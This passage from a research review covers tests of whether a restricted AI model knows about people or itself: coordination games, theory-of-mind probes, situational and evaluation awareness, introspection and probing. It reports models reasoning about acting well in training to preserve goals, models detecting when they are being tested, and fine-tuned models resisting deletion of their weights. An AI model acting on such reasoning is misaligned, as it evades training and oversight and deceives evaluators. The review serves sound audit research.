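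Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a small kitchen earn a shared reward by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and serving it. They recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained one agent with this imitation as its partner, and other agents with either copies of themselves or a population of other agents as partners. Each of 60 people played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. People scored higher with the agent trained with the imitation than with the other agents in three of the kitchens, and about as well as with the best of the others in the remaining two.

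The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its human partner to take soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they tended to go round the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These results suggest that testers could detect a model's ignorance of people from its poor teamwork, but later experiments have undermined that idea. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. They then trained a new agent to play well with all the saved versions. It had no human data, but 114 people scored more with it than with an agent trained on an imitation of human players, and they preferred it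 as a partner. Practice with the less skilled, unfinished versions seems to have prepared it for people. Without them, the new agent and a simulated human partner delivered only 4.7 soups on average instead of 10.6.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might also learn to play well with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by training an agent through self-play alone in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. With 80 human participants, it scored higher than an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, even though only the other agent had trained in the test kitchens. It scored lower than an agent trained by the best existing method for a single kitchen, but participants rated it the better partner and collided with it less.

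Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a game-playing agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people, it outscored all five other methods tested. Although it had learned from other programs, it predicted its human partners' movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely tracked how much experience people said they had with the game.

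Good teamwork therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned about people, and an agent that works poorly with a partner might still know what the partner will do but have only one way of playing. Predictions are a more direct test, but they need a sensible baseline. Random guessing is right one time in five, because an agent can move in four directions or stay put. However, Strouse and colleagues noticed that people in this game rarely move, so a program that always predicts "stay" could do much better without knowing anything else about its partner. As with the Psych-101 transcripts, testers should also score the first predictions in a game separately from later ones.

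These experiments mean that leaving human data out of a restricted model's training may not be enough to keep it from learning about people if it still trains with other agents, because its knowledge of clumsy, varied programs can partly carry over to people.

### Networks that learn to predict other agents

In Overcooked, predicting the partner was a by-product of learning to cook. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network, ToMnet, solely to predict what other agents would do next. ToMnet learned this from observations of simple programs moving around a small grid and collecting coloured objects.

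ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises an agent's character, such as which object it prefers, from records of the agent's earlier games. The second summarises the agent's state of mind from the current game so far. The third combines both summaries with the current position to predict the agent's next move. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the network no information about which kinds of agent existed, but it learned to represent blind agents differently from sighted ones. Among sighted agents without memory, it also separated those that followed walls on one side from those that followed them on the other. The researchers hadn't known about this difference.

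They also built a version of the false-belief task for ToMnet. An agent that could see only a 5 × 5 square around itself had to visit a certain spot before collecting its favourite object. When it reached the spot, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent at first headed for the old location, just as David goes to the garage. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, but learned to predict where the agent would go, even for agents it had not encountered before. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes several later grid versions of the task, including one with keys and doors.

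Testers could use the same design on any restricted model that predicts how objects move. The model doesn't have to answer a question about beliefs, because its prediction of the agent's next step serves as the answer. As with the stories, testers need a matching case in which the agent sees the swap. They also need to check that the model can predict movement on the grid at all, for example by testing it with agents that see everything.

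However, ToMnet could have learned the right answer from examples. Swaps occurred about one time in ten in its training data, which therefore included many examples of what agents do after a swap they didn't see. ToMnet may have learned that agents act on what they believe, or only that they walk to where their favourite object was when it was last within two squares of them.

### Measuring surprise

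Infants can't answer questions either, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. In a 1998 experiment, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy, as though they had expected the person to want the same toy. They did not show this pattern when a rod replaced the hand.

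*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts this method for machines. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), the benchmark's five sets of tasks test whether a model expects agents to take efficient routes, to keep the same preferences, to differ from each other in their preferences, to pursue goals they can reach, and to take the steps needed to reach them. In each episode, the model sees eight short scenes that show how an agent behaves, then a final scene that is either plausible or implausible given the first eight. Testers compare the model's surprise at matched plausible and implausible final scenes.

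For a model that gives probabilities, the surprise at an event is

S = −log₂ p(event)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent going to its usual object and 0.05 to the agent going to the other one, its surprise is 2.3 bits for the plausible scene and 4.3 bits for the implausible one. The model passes that pair because its surprise is higher for the implausible scene. For a model that outputs predicted images instead of probabilities, testers can use the difference between the predicted and actual images. Guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

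Surprise tests suit a restricted model because they need no instructions, unfamiliar words or further training. But surprise also depends on features unrelated to goals. For example, a scene with more movement will surprise most models more because it is harder to predict. Swapping the objects, as Woodward did, helps because the implausible reach then follows the familiar path. A model that has learned only about paths should therefore be more surprised by the plausible reach.

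A model might also fail because it can't follow the animation. Testers can check this with physical events, such as a ball passing through a wall. They also need a positive control to show that the agent scenes work. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark* provides one, a program with built-in assumptions about agents' goals. This control shows that the benchmark can be solved, but not that a neural network of a given size should be able to solve it.

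A pass is ambiguous too, because the model could learn from the eight opening scenes that this shape ends up next to the red object without representing the shape as wanting anything. As a control, testers can adapt Woodward's rod by showing the same movements with a conveyor belt carrying the shape. If the model's surprise is just as high when the belt takes the shape to the other object, it has probably learned a pattern of movement.

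### The logical problem

Ape researchers have argued about this ambiguity for decades. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. They may have understood what the rival saw, or they may have followed a rule such as "leave food alone if a dominant animal is facing it with nothing in between".

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that more experiments of the same kind could not settle the matter. An animal can't observe another's mind directly, so it has to infer what the other sees from cues such as where its head is pointing. Any animal that can do this must already be able to detect the cues and connect them with behaviour. A rule that goes straight from cue to behaviour would then predict the same result, so the experiment can't show whether the animal also reasons about the other's mind.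 The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem.

Povinelli and Vonk favoured a test proposed earlier by Cecilia Heyes, in which the animal must draw on its own experience. An ape tries on two visors that differ in colour. Both look opaque from the outside, but the wearer can see through one of them. The ape then meets people wearing the visors. It has never seen how anyone behaves in either visor, so it has no rule about how the wearers will act, but it could reason that the person in the opaque one cannot see.

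The results for apes have been mixed but fairly encouraging. In 2015, Katja Karg and colleagues tested chimpanzees with objects that worked like the visors. The chimpanzees used their own experience when competing with a person for food, but not when following a person's gaze. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues combined the idea with a false-belief task. Apes that had learned a screen was opaque looked towards the place where a person behind it would wrongly search, but apes that had learned it was see-through did not show this pattern.

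Lurz doesn't think the visor test solves the problem. An ape could learn from its own experience that the opaque visor blocks the line between eyes and objects, then apply its rule about lines of gaze to the person wearing it. He proposed tests in which things look different from how they are. For example, a lens might make the smaller of two grapes look larger to a rival. Both grapes are in the rival's line of gaze, so a rule about lines can't predict which one it will go for. Chimpanzees can learn to pick the larger grape for themselves despite such lenses. They would need this ability to pass the test, but it doesn't show what they expect a rival to do.

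Andrew Whiten suggested looking for the simpler explanation instead. If an animal uses many cues to make many different predictions, a separate rule for every combination becomes unwieldy. It is simpler to suppose that the cues all feed into one internal state, such as "she knows where the food is", which produces all the predictions. Povinelli and Vonk's reply applies here too, because that state could still summarise the other animal's behaviour rather than represent her mind.

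Researchers can run these tests better on neural networks than on apes, because they control everything a network has seen. They could train an agent on a grid where a red cap blanks out its view and a blue cap doesn't, without showing it another agent in a cap, and then test whether it can predict what an agent in a red cap does after the objects swap. They could also inspect the network for the single internal state that Whiten described. Sahin and colleagues found that language models use largely the same components for beliefs, photographs and Python lists, which suggests a shared state that isn't specific to minds.

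The logical problem is less serious when the goal is to show ignorance than when it is to show that apes understand minds. A restricted model that fails a well-controlled prediction test has shown neither an understanding of minds nor a rule that could substitute for it. If the model passes, it hardly matters which of the two it has, because rules of thumb that predict the judges' verdicts would also compromise an audit.

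### Checking an exclusion by prediction error

Prediction error can also test a model's knowledge of a whole excluded category at once. The clearest example is Evo 2, the genome model trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its developers found that it predicted sequences from those viruses much less accurately than sequences from the kinds of genome it had trained on.

The usual measure is perplexity, e^L, where L is the average loss per letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that correctly predicts every letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The test needs no questions or expert marking, and it covers every sequence in the sample.

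Some sequences are hard for any model to predict, so a high error on the excluded group doesn't by itself show that the exclusion caused it. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would show how low the error could have been. A model might also predict most of the excluded group badly but do well on the parts that resemble something in its training data, and an average would hide this. Testers should therefore report the best-predicted sequences as well as the mean.

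The same check is harder to apply to people, because human behaviour overlaps with sensible behaviour much more than one group of genomes overlaps with another. In chess, testers would need two reference points, which are a self-play engine with no human data and a twin trained on human games. A strong engine gives bad moves almost no probability, which would make its loss on human games enormous, so testers should first soften its probabilities with an adjustable setting like β in the rational-choice formula. The restricted model's share of the human-specific knowledge is then roughly

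(L_engine − L_restricted) / (L_engine − L_twin)

Suppose the engine has a loss of 2.10 per move on human games, the twin 1.50 and the restricted model 2.04. The restricted model has closed 0.06 of the 0.60 gap between the engine and the twin, or 10%. If testers used random guessing as the baseline instead, which has a loss of about 3.4 with 30 legal moves, the restricted model would have closed 72% of the gap to the twin, but most of that improvement would come from knowledge of chess.

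## Measuring whether a model knows it is a trained AI

The proposed restriction would exclude knowledge of AI systems as well as people, and tests of social knowledge cannot show whether it kept out knowledge of AI. For example, a model could predict a beginner's chess blunders without knowing that it is a neural network. Self-knowledge is also hard to test because asking a model about itself tends to give away part of the answer.

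### The parts of self-knowledge

Testers can divide a model's self-knowledge into five parts. The model may know that AI systems exist and that it is one of them. It may know facts about its training, such as what data it learned from. It may also know whether its developers are currently training it, testing it or letting customers use it, and what it would do in a given case.

A model could learn more facts about AI without realising that it is an AI. The philosopher John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that the bag is in his own trolley. He knew all along that somebody was making a mess, but a fuller description of that person might not have helped him, because he didn't know that it described him.

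A model that has only been pretrained is in a similar position. People wrote most of its training text, so "I" in that text nearly always means a person, and when the model continues a diary, it writes as the diarist. Conversely, a model could predict its own answers to sums without any concept of AI.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a pattern of reasoning that seems to combine all five parts. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found it while reading transcripts of standard evaluations of the language model GLM-5.3. Nothing in the test environments mentioned training or future models, but the model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might become training data, and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. To reason this way, a model has to take itself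 to be an AI, know roughly how training works, suspect that it is in training, and have a view of how it would act afterwards.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted.

In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes similar reasoning during reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In some cases the model used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. A restricted model might be able to do the same without any documents about its training. It would need only some awareness of its own habits and the idea that a process selected them, which it could get from the many examples of optimisation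 in an engineering corpus.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The broadest test of self-knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories.

| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about itself, such as whether it can smell or which company trained it |
| Influence | Judge which things in the world it could affect |
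| Introspection | Report on its own processing, such as which word its answer to a prompt would begin with |
| Stages | Tell whether a piece of text comes from pretraining, from a test or from real use |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from writing by people or other models |
| ID-leverage | Follow an instruction that depends on which model it is |
| Anti-imitation | Do something that imitating human text would not teach, such as giving one of two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% |

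Laine and colleagues tested 16 models and compared them with guessing and, on some tasks, with people who played the part of a language model. Every model beat guessing, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind people on some tasks. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are likely to be less lasting than the finding that chat models did better than the pretrained models they came from, although they were no better at general knowledge. Much of what the benchmark measures therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, so developers of a restricted model should test it before and after fine-tuning.

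Most of the questions would suit a restricted model badly, because they give it information about itself. Asking a model whether it can smell, for example, tells it that there is a "you" whose abilities are in doubt. Laine and colleagues ran their questions with and without a prompt telling the model that it was a language model. Comparing the two scores would be more useful here than either score alone. Suppose a restricted model gets 30% of the Facts questions right without the prompt and 33% with it, while its twin goes from 45% to 70%. The restricted model can work out far less than its twin from being told what it is. Tice and colleagues' twins differed in a similar way, but in their choices rather than their knowledge.

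Self-recognition tests have a different weakness. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to other text, so it could pick out its own writing from that probability alone, without knowing that it wrote it.

Published questions can also end up in later training data. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) checks for this by measuring how well a model predicts the wording of the questions. For a restricted model, this check would also help find residual content about AI.

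### Telling a test from real use

Recent work has concentrated on the Stages category, because safety tests lose their value if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 transcripts of AI systems being tested and 333 of AI systems in real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five yes-or-no questions about where the transcript came from. The model's score for a transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test.

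Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best, though stronger models have come out since.

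The score depends on which questions are asked and which model wrote the transcripts of real use. Questions that worked well for one model could be close to useless for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. The transcripts' source explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge model rated conversations with Claude as the most natural.

Open models are worse at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion weights. On a similar task, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Fine-tuning to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

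Some of these models were probably recognising the format of the prompts. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

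A restricted model would also know about question formats, since textbooks are full of exercises with lettered options. It could therefore tell test questions from other text without knowing that anybody tests AI systems. This ability could still change its behaviour. If the model treats exercises differently from other problems, developers who test it with exercises will get a misleading impression of it.

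Asking a model whether something is a test may itself suggest the idea. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* by training probes on the activations of Llama 3.3. Their preferred probe separated test prompts from real ones in Laine and colleagues' dataset with an AUROC of 0.816. A random probe reached 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or the number of special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598. Length or punctuation alone therefore doesn't explain the probe's score, but other features of format might.

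When Nguyen and colleagues ran the probe on datasets designed to catch models deceiving people, it classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests and 94% of those about deliberate underperformance. It classified only 37% of the prompts in a dataset of short, realistic situations as tests.

A probe's results can disagree completely with a model's answers. Nayan and colleagues reworded the questions from Laine and colleagues' dataset so that models' answers fell below chance, and found that probes still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. A tester who relied on the answers would have concluded that the models could no longer tell the difference. But a probe can also find a difference that the model doesn't use. A model such as talkie would be a good control, because almost nothing in its training text could have taught it that people test language models. If a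 probe separates the two kinds of prompt equally well in talkie and in a restricted model, its accuracy is not evidence that the restricted model knows about testing.

A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it knows it is a trained AI, either. OpenAI's researchers report that, late in one training run, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

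### When "I am an AI" is a trained phrase

Developers usually fine-tune chat models to introduce themselves as AI systems, so when a model says it is an AI, that alone shows little more than that the fine-tuning worked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from grounding. A self-report is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If a transformer calls itself one only because it learned the phrase, its report is accurate but not grounded, since it would say the same if its architecture were different.

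A model's report about itself may seem to be based on its actual state when it isn't. For example, researchers had found that a language model could write a sentence and then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

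A phrase learned in training can still have large effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to. The accounts identified the model with its weights, the process currently running, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. For each account, they used 1,200 short dialogues and removed any statement of a wish, an intention or a value before training.

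They then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one of these things and leave the rest alone. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for the running process and 8 for the goal. On the other proposals, 14 of the 20 average changes were towards acceptance, so the models didn't become more resistant to change in general. Models trained to identify with their weights also accepted an exact copy as themselves in 70% of responses, compared with fewer than 1% for the original models.

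Hao and Ho's models already knew what a checkpoint is and what deleting one does. This suggests a test of how well a restricted model understands the sentence "I am my weights". Developers could fine-tune copies of the restricted model and its twin on that sentence in the same way, then tell both copies about the deletion of a file of numbers. If both repeat the sentence but only the twin objects to the deletion, the restricted model has probably learned the words without their implications. The developers should then discard both copies, because the fine-tuning gives them self-knowledge.

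### Checking self-reports against a model's internals

A model might also deny something about itself that it internally represents as true. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mismatch about sentience. They put about 50 general questions to models from three open families, such as whether "you" have subjective experiences, and repeated each question about humans and about language models in general. They also asked a negated form of every question to see whether the answers were consistent.

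To find out what the models took to be true, the researchers trained classifiers on the models' activations for questions with known answers. A classifier trained only on honest answers might just learn to predict what the model is about to write, so in some runs the researchers told the models to answer every question "yes" or every question "no", while the classifier still had to find the true answer. They also included questions that chat models have a reason to answer falsely, such as whether the model knows how to build a weapon.

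Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for questions about humans and 0.12 for questions about itself. The most reliable classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07, so the model's denials matched what it seemed to represent as true. The classifier could also detect false denials. Its output was close to one when the model denied knowing about fraud or hacking, even though the classifier's training questions didn't cover those subjects.

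The same method could test whether a restricted model represents itself as a trained AI while saying otherwise. The known-answer questions would have to come from the model's own subjects, and the tester would have to be sure that the model takes "you" to mean itself. Even ordinary models misread "you". When Kaiser and Enderby asked about hearing, touch, smell and taste, GPT-OSS-20B gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 for itself but only 0.04 for language models in general. Models' written reasoning suggests they often took "you" to mean the person asking. A restricted model, trained on hardly any conversations, could make this mistake much more often. A classifier also would not distinguish a trained phrase from real understanding, because a model can represent a sentence as true without being able to draw conclusions from it.

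### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other tests avoid self-description and check whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their answers to imagined prompts. For instance, a model saw the start of a number sequence and had to say, without first writing out its reasoning, whether the next number it would write was even or odd. The researchers then gave it only the sequence and checked the number it wrote.

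Before fine-tuning, models did little better than always naming the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

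Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, which changed its behaviour without training it to predict the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that a model first works out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why the method failed when the answer would be long, such as when the model had to name the main character of a story it would write.

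Later results conflict. Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), controlled for how similar the compared models were, because a model may predict itself well for the same reason that it would predict a near-copy well. They found no sign that models have special access to their own knowledge of grammar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage for self-prediction when two models with 8 billion weights learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed.

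For a domain-restricted model, the dispute matters less than it seems to. If a model can run its usual computation and report a property of the result, it can predict itself however its training data was filtered, so success at self-prediction would not mean that the restriction had failed. Learning to predict themselves also did not make Binder and colleagues' models better informed in general. On Laine and colleagues' dataset, they improved on a task much like the training but not consistently on the others.

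Binder and colleagues point out that a model that knows the scope of its own knowledge might infer facts about how people test and use it. A restricted model that noticed it knew a lot of physics but nothing about who discovered it would have a clue that somebody had chosen its data. Testers could ask the model which subjects it expects to do badly in, and then whether it can explain why.

### Detecting an injected concept

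Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. He obtained a pattern for a concept such as shouting by subtracting the model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

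Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The production models never reported an injected concept across 100 trials without an injection. When the models did detect an injection, they reported it at the start of their reply, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept. A model that noticed the concept only by reading its own output would not have met Lindsey's conditions.

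The detection seems real but crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of trials at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting where detection worked well, injections also led it to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials.

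*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which an instruction in the prompt told the model to be obsessed with something. Two of the models that could detect injections often reported these instructions as injections too. When the options were an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, they could not reliably tell an altered prompt from altered activations. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that it concerns their own activations.

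This test would be a poor choice for a restricted model, because the model would learn from the instructions that it has a neural network and that experimenters can alter it. A restricted model might well detect an odd pattern in its activations, but a model of bridges could do that without any self-knowledge.

### Games that need no self-description

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed methods from research on animals, which can show that they are unsure by declining a trial. In his Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions, so the model learns how good the teammate is. The model then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible.

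Suppose the model and its teammate would each get 60% of the questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model hands questions to its teammate at random, the team scores 60%. If it hands over exactly those it would get wrong, the team scores 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84%. A score between these suggests that the model has some sense of what it knows, provided it isn't just handing over questions that look hard to anyone. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlations between the models' choices and their own confidence or accuracy were at most about 0.3 to 0.5 and varied between sets of questions.

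The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model is told that its previous answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to choose a different one. A model with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour would always change its answer. In a comparison condition, the model is told only that its answer was lost. Of the 12 models in this analysis, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets of questions, an effect that other strategies could not explain.

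Both games could use physics problems and a second program as the teammate, so they would suit a restricted model better than most tests of self-knowledge. They measure only whether the model can use information about its own answers. A high score would show that a restricted model could collect evidence about itself, but the tester would still have to find out whether the model had any idea what kind of thing it was.

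### Consciousness tests and filtered pretraining

Some researchers who want to test machines for consciousness are also interested in models that have never read about minds. In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test called the AI Consciousness Test. Examiners would talk to a machine and see how readily it grasps ideas that people understand through their own experience, such as swapping bodies or surviving death. At the most demanding level, the machine would have to come up with such ideas itself. The test works only if the machine has had no access to what people have written about consciousness. Chat models trained on the web don't meet this condition, so they could repeat what they had read.

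In 2026, some independent researchers proposed pretraining a language model on a corpus without any mention of consciousness or similar ideas, in the hope that it would help interpret what current models say about themselves. In an earlier experiment, a Llama model was more likely to claim consciousness when researchers suppressed activation features linked to deception and role-play. The model may normally hide a belief that it is conscious, or it may have learned from human text that whoever writes fluently is conscious. A model that had never read about consciousness could help separate these explanations.

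The proposers would like a model with a trillion weights because they expect small models to show little of interest. They estimate that the computing would cost $3 million to $30 million. Others think 30 billion weights might be enough. One researcher has already trained models with about 3 billion weights and plans final versions with about 8 billion. Building the filter has been the hard part, since after a positive result anyone could search the published corpus and find a passage the filter missed. The plan is to publish preliminary results first, then all the data and models.

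Deciding what to remove is harder still. Fiction constantly describes people wondering, remembering and pretending, even where nobody mentions consciousness. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would also remove much ordinary prose, while a looser one would leave the structure of the idea in the text. Patil and colleagues' models learned grammatical patterns without seeing direct examples of them, and a large model might piece together a concept of experience in the same way.

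Under the proposal, an independent tester would plant passages about consciousness in the corpus and check whether the filter catches them. This is a useful way to estimate recall when real misses are too rare to count. If the filter catches 990 of 1,000 planted passages, its recall is about 99% for passages like those, but it may be much lower for kinds the tester did not think of.

A further control would be a second model, trained in the same way but with a different concept removed, such as love. If both models reconstruct their missing concept about equally well, the experiment shows how language models fill gaps and nothing special about consciousness. Developers of a domain-restricted model could use the same control by removing all mention of ships from one corpus and of AI from another, then comparing how close each model gets to the missing idea. If the model trained without mentions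 of AI gets much closer, it might be drawing on evidence about itself, although AI might also be easier to infer from a corpus full of computing.

Questioning such a model is also difficult, because it wouldn't have learned what "conscious" means. One suggestion is to look for the intuitions behind the word. For example, people tend to find it meaningful to ask whether two observers might see colours differently without ever noticing, and an examiner could describe that possibility in plain terms. One critic of the project objects that a model with a thorough filter would not understand the questions, while the answers of a model with a leaky filter would show only what the filter had let through. This is a serious problem for research on consciousness, since the answers might not be evidence about the model's experience. It is much less serious for a domain-restricted model, because its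 developers are trying to find out what the filter let through.

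## Probing internal representations for people, minds and deception

Testers can train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's activations to find knowledge that the model stores but does not express. This works even if the model cannot answer questions, but both high and low scores are easy to misread.

### Training a probe

Suppose testers want to know whether a model represents that a character's belief is out of date. They write 2,000 stories like the one about David and the wine. David misses the move in half of them, which the testers label 1, and sees it in the other half, which they label 0.

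They then run each story through the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so the testers choose one layer and one position, such as the last word, and record the activations there. Each story yields a list of several thousand numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability that the label is 1:

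p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels higher probabilities, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The testers train the probe on 1,500 stories and score it on the other 500. The test stories should use different characters, objects and wording from the training stories, or the probe could succeed by matching familiar sentences. The trained w also defines a direction, a pattern of change across the activations that raises the probe's output.

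### Random labels and position effects

A probe can score highly because of what it learns in training, even if the model never performs the task. Activations preserve much of the information in the text, so a flexible probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. The labels were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words.

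A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on real ones.

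Low selectivity doesn't prove that the model lacks the property. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means the tester can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. The control can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random labels, even though other comparisons had found it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with a random task. If a representation makes words easy to identify, a probe can also easily memorise their random labels.

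Control labels work best when they preserve the shortcut that testers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when researchers copied them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. For belief stories, testers could similarly shuffle labels among stories that follow the same template.

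### How hard the labels are to learn

Accuracy leaves out how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by imagining that Alice has to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. She sends a small first block of labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total cost in bits is

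L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and each p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks. If the model represents the property clearly, a few examples are enough to learn it, and the later labels become cheap to send.

Measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

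### A probe that scores 80% on a trained model and 74% on an untrained one

Testers should also run the probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights scramble the input but preserve most of its information, so a probe can still recover a good deal about which words a story contains.

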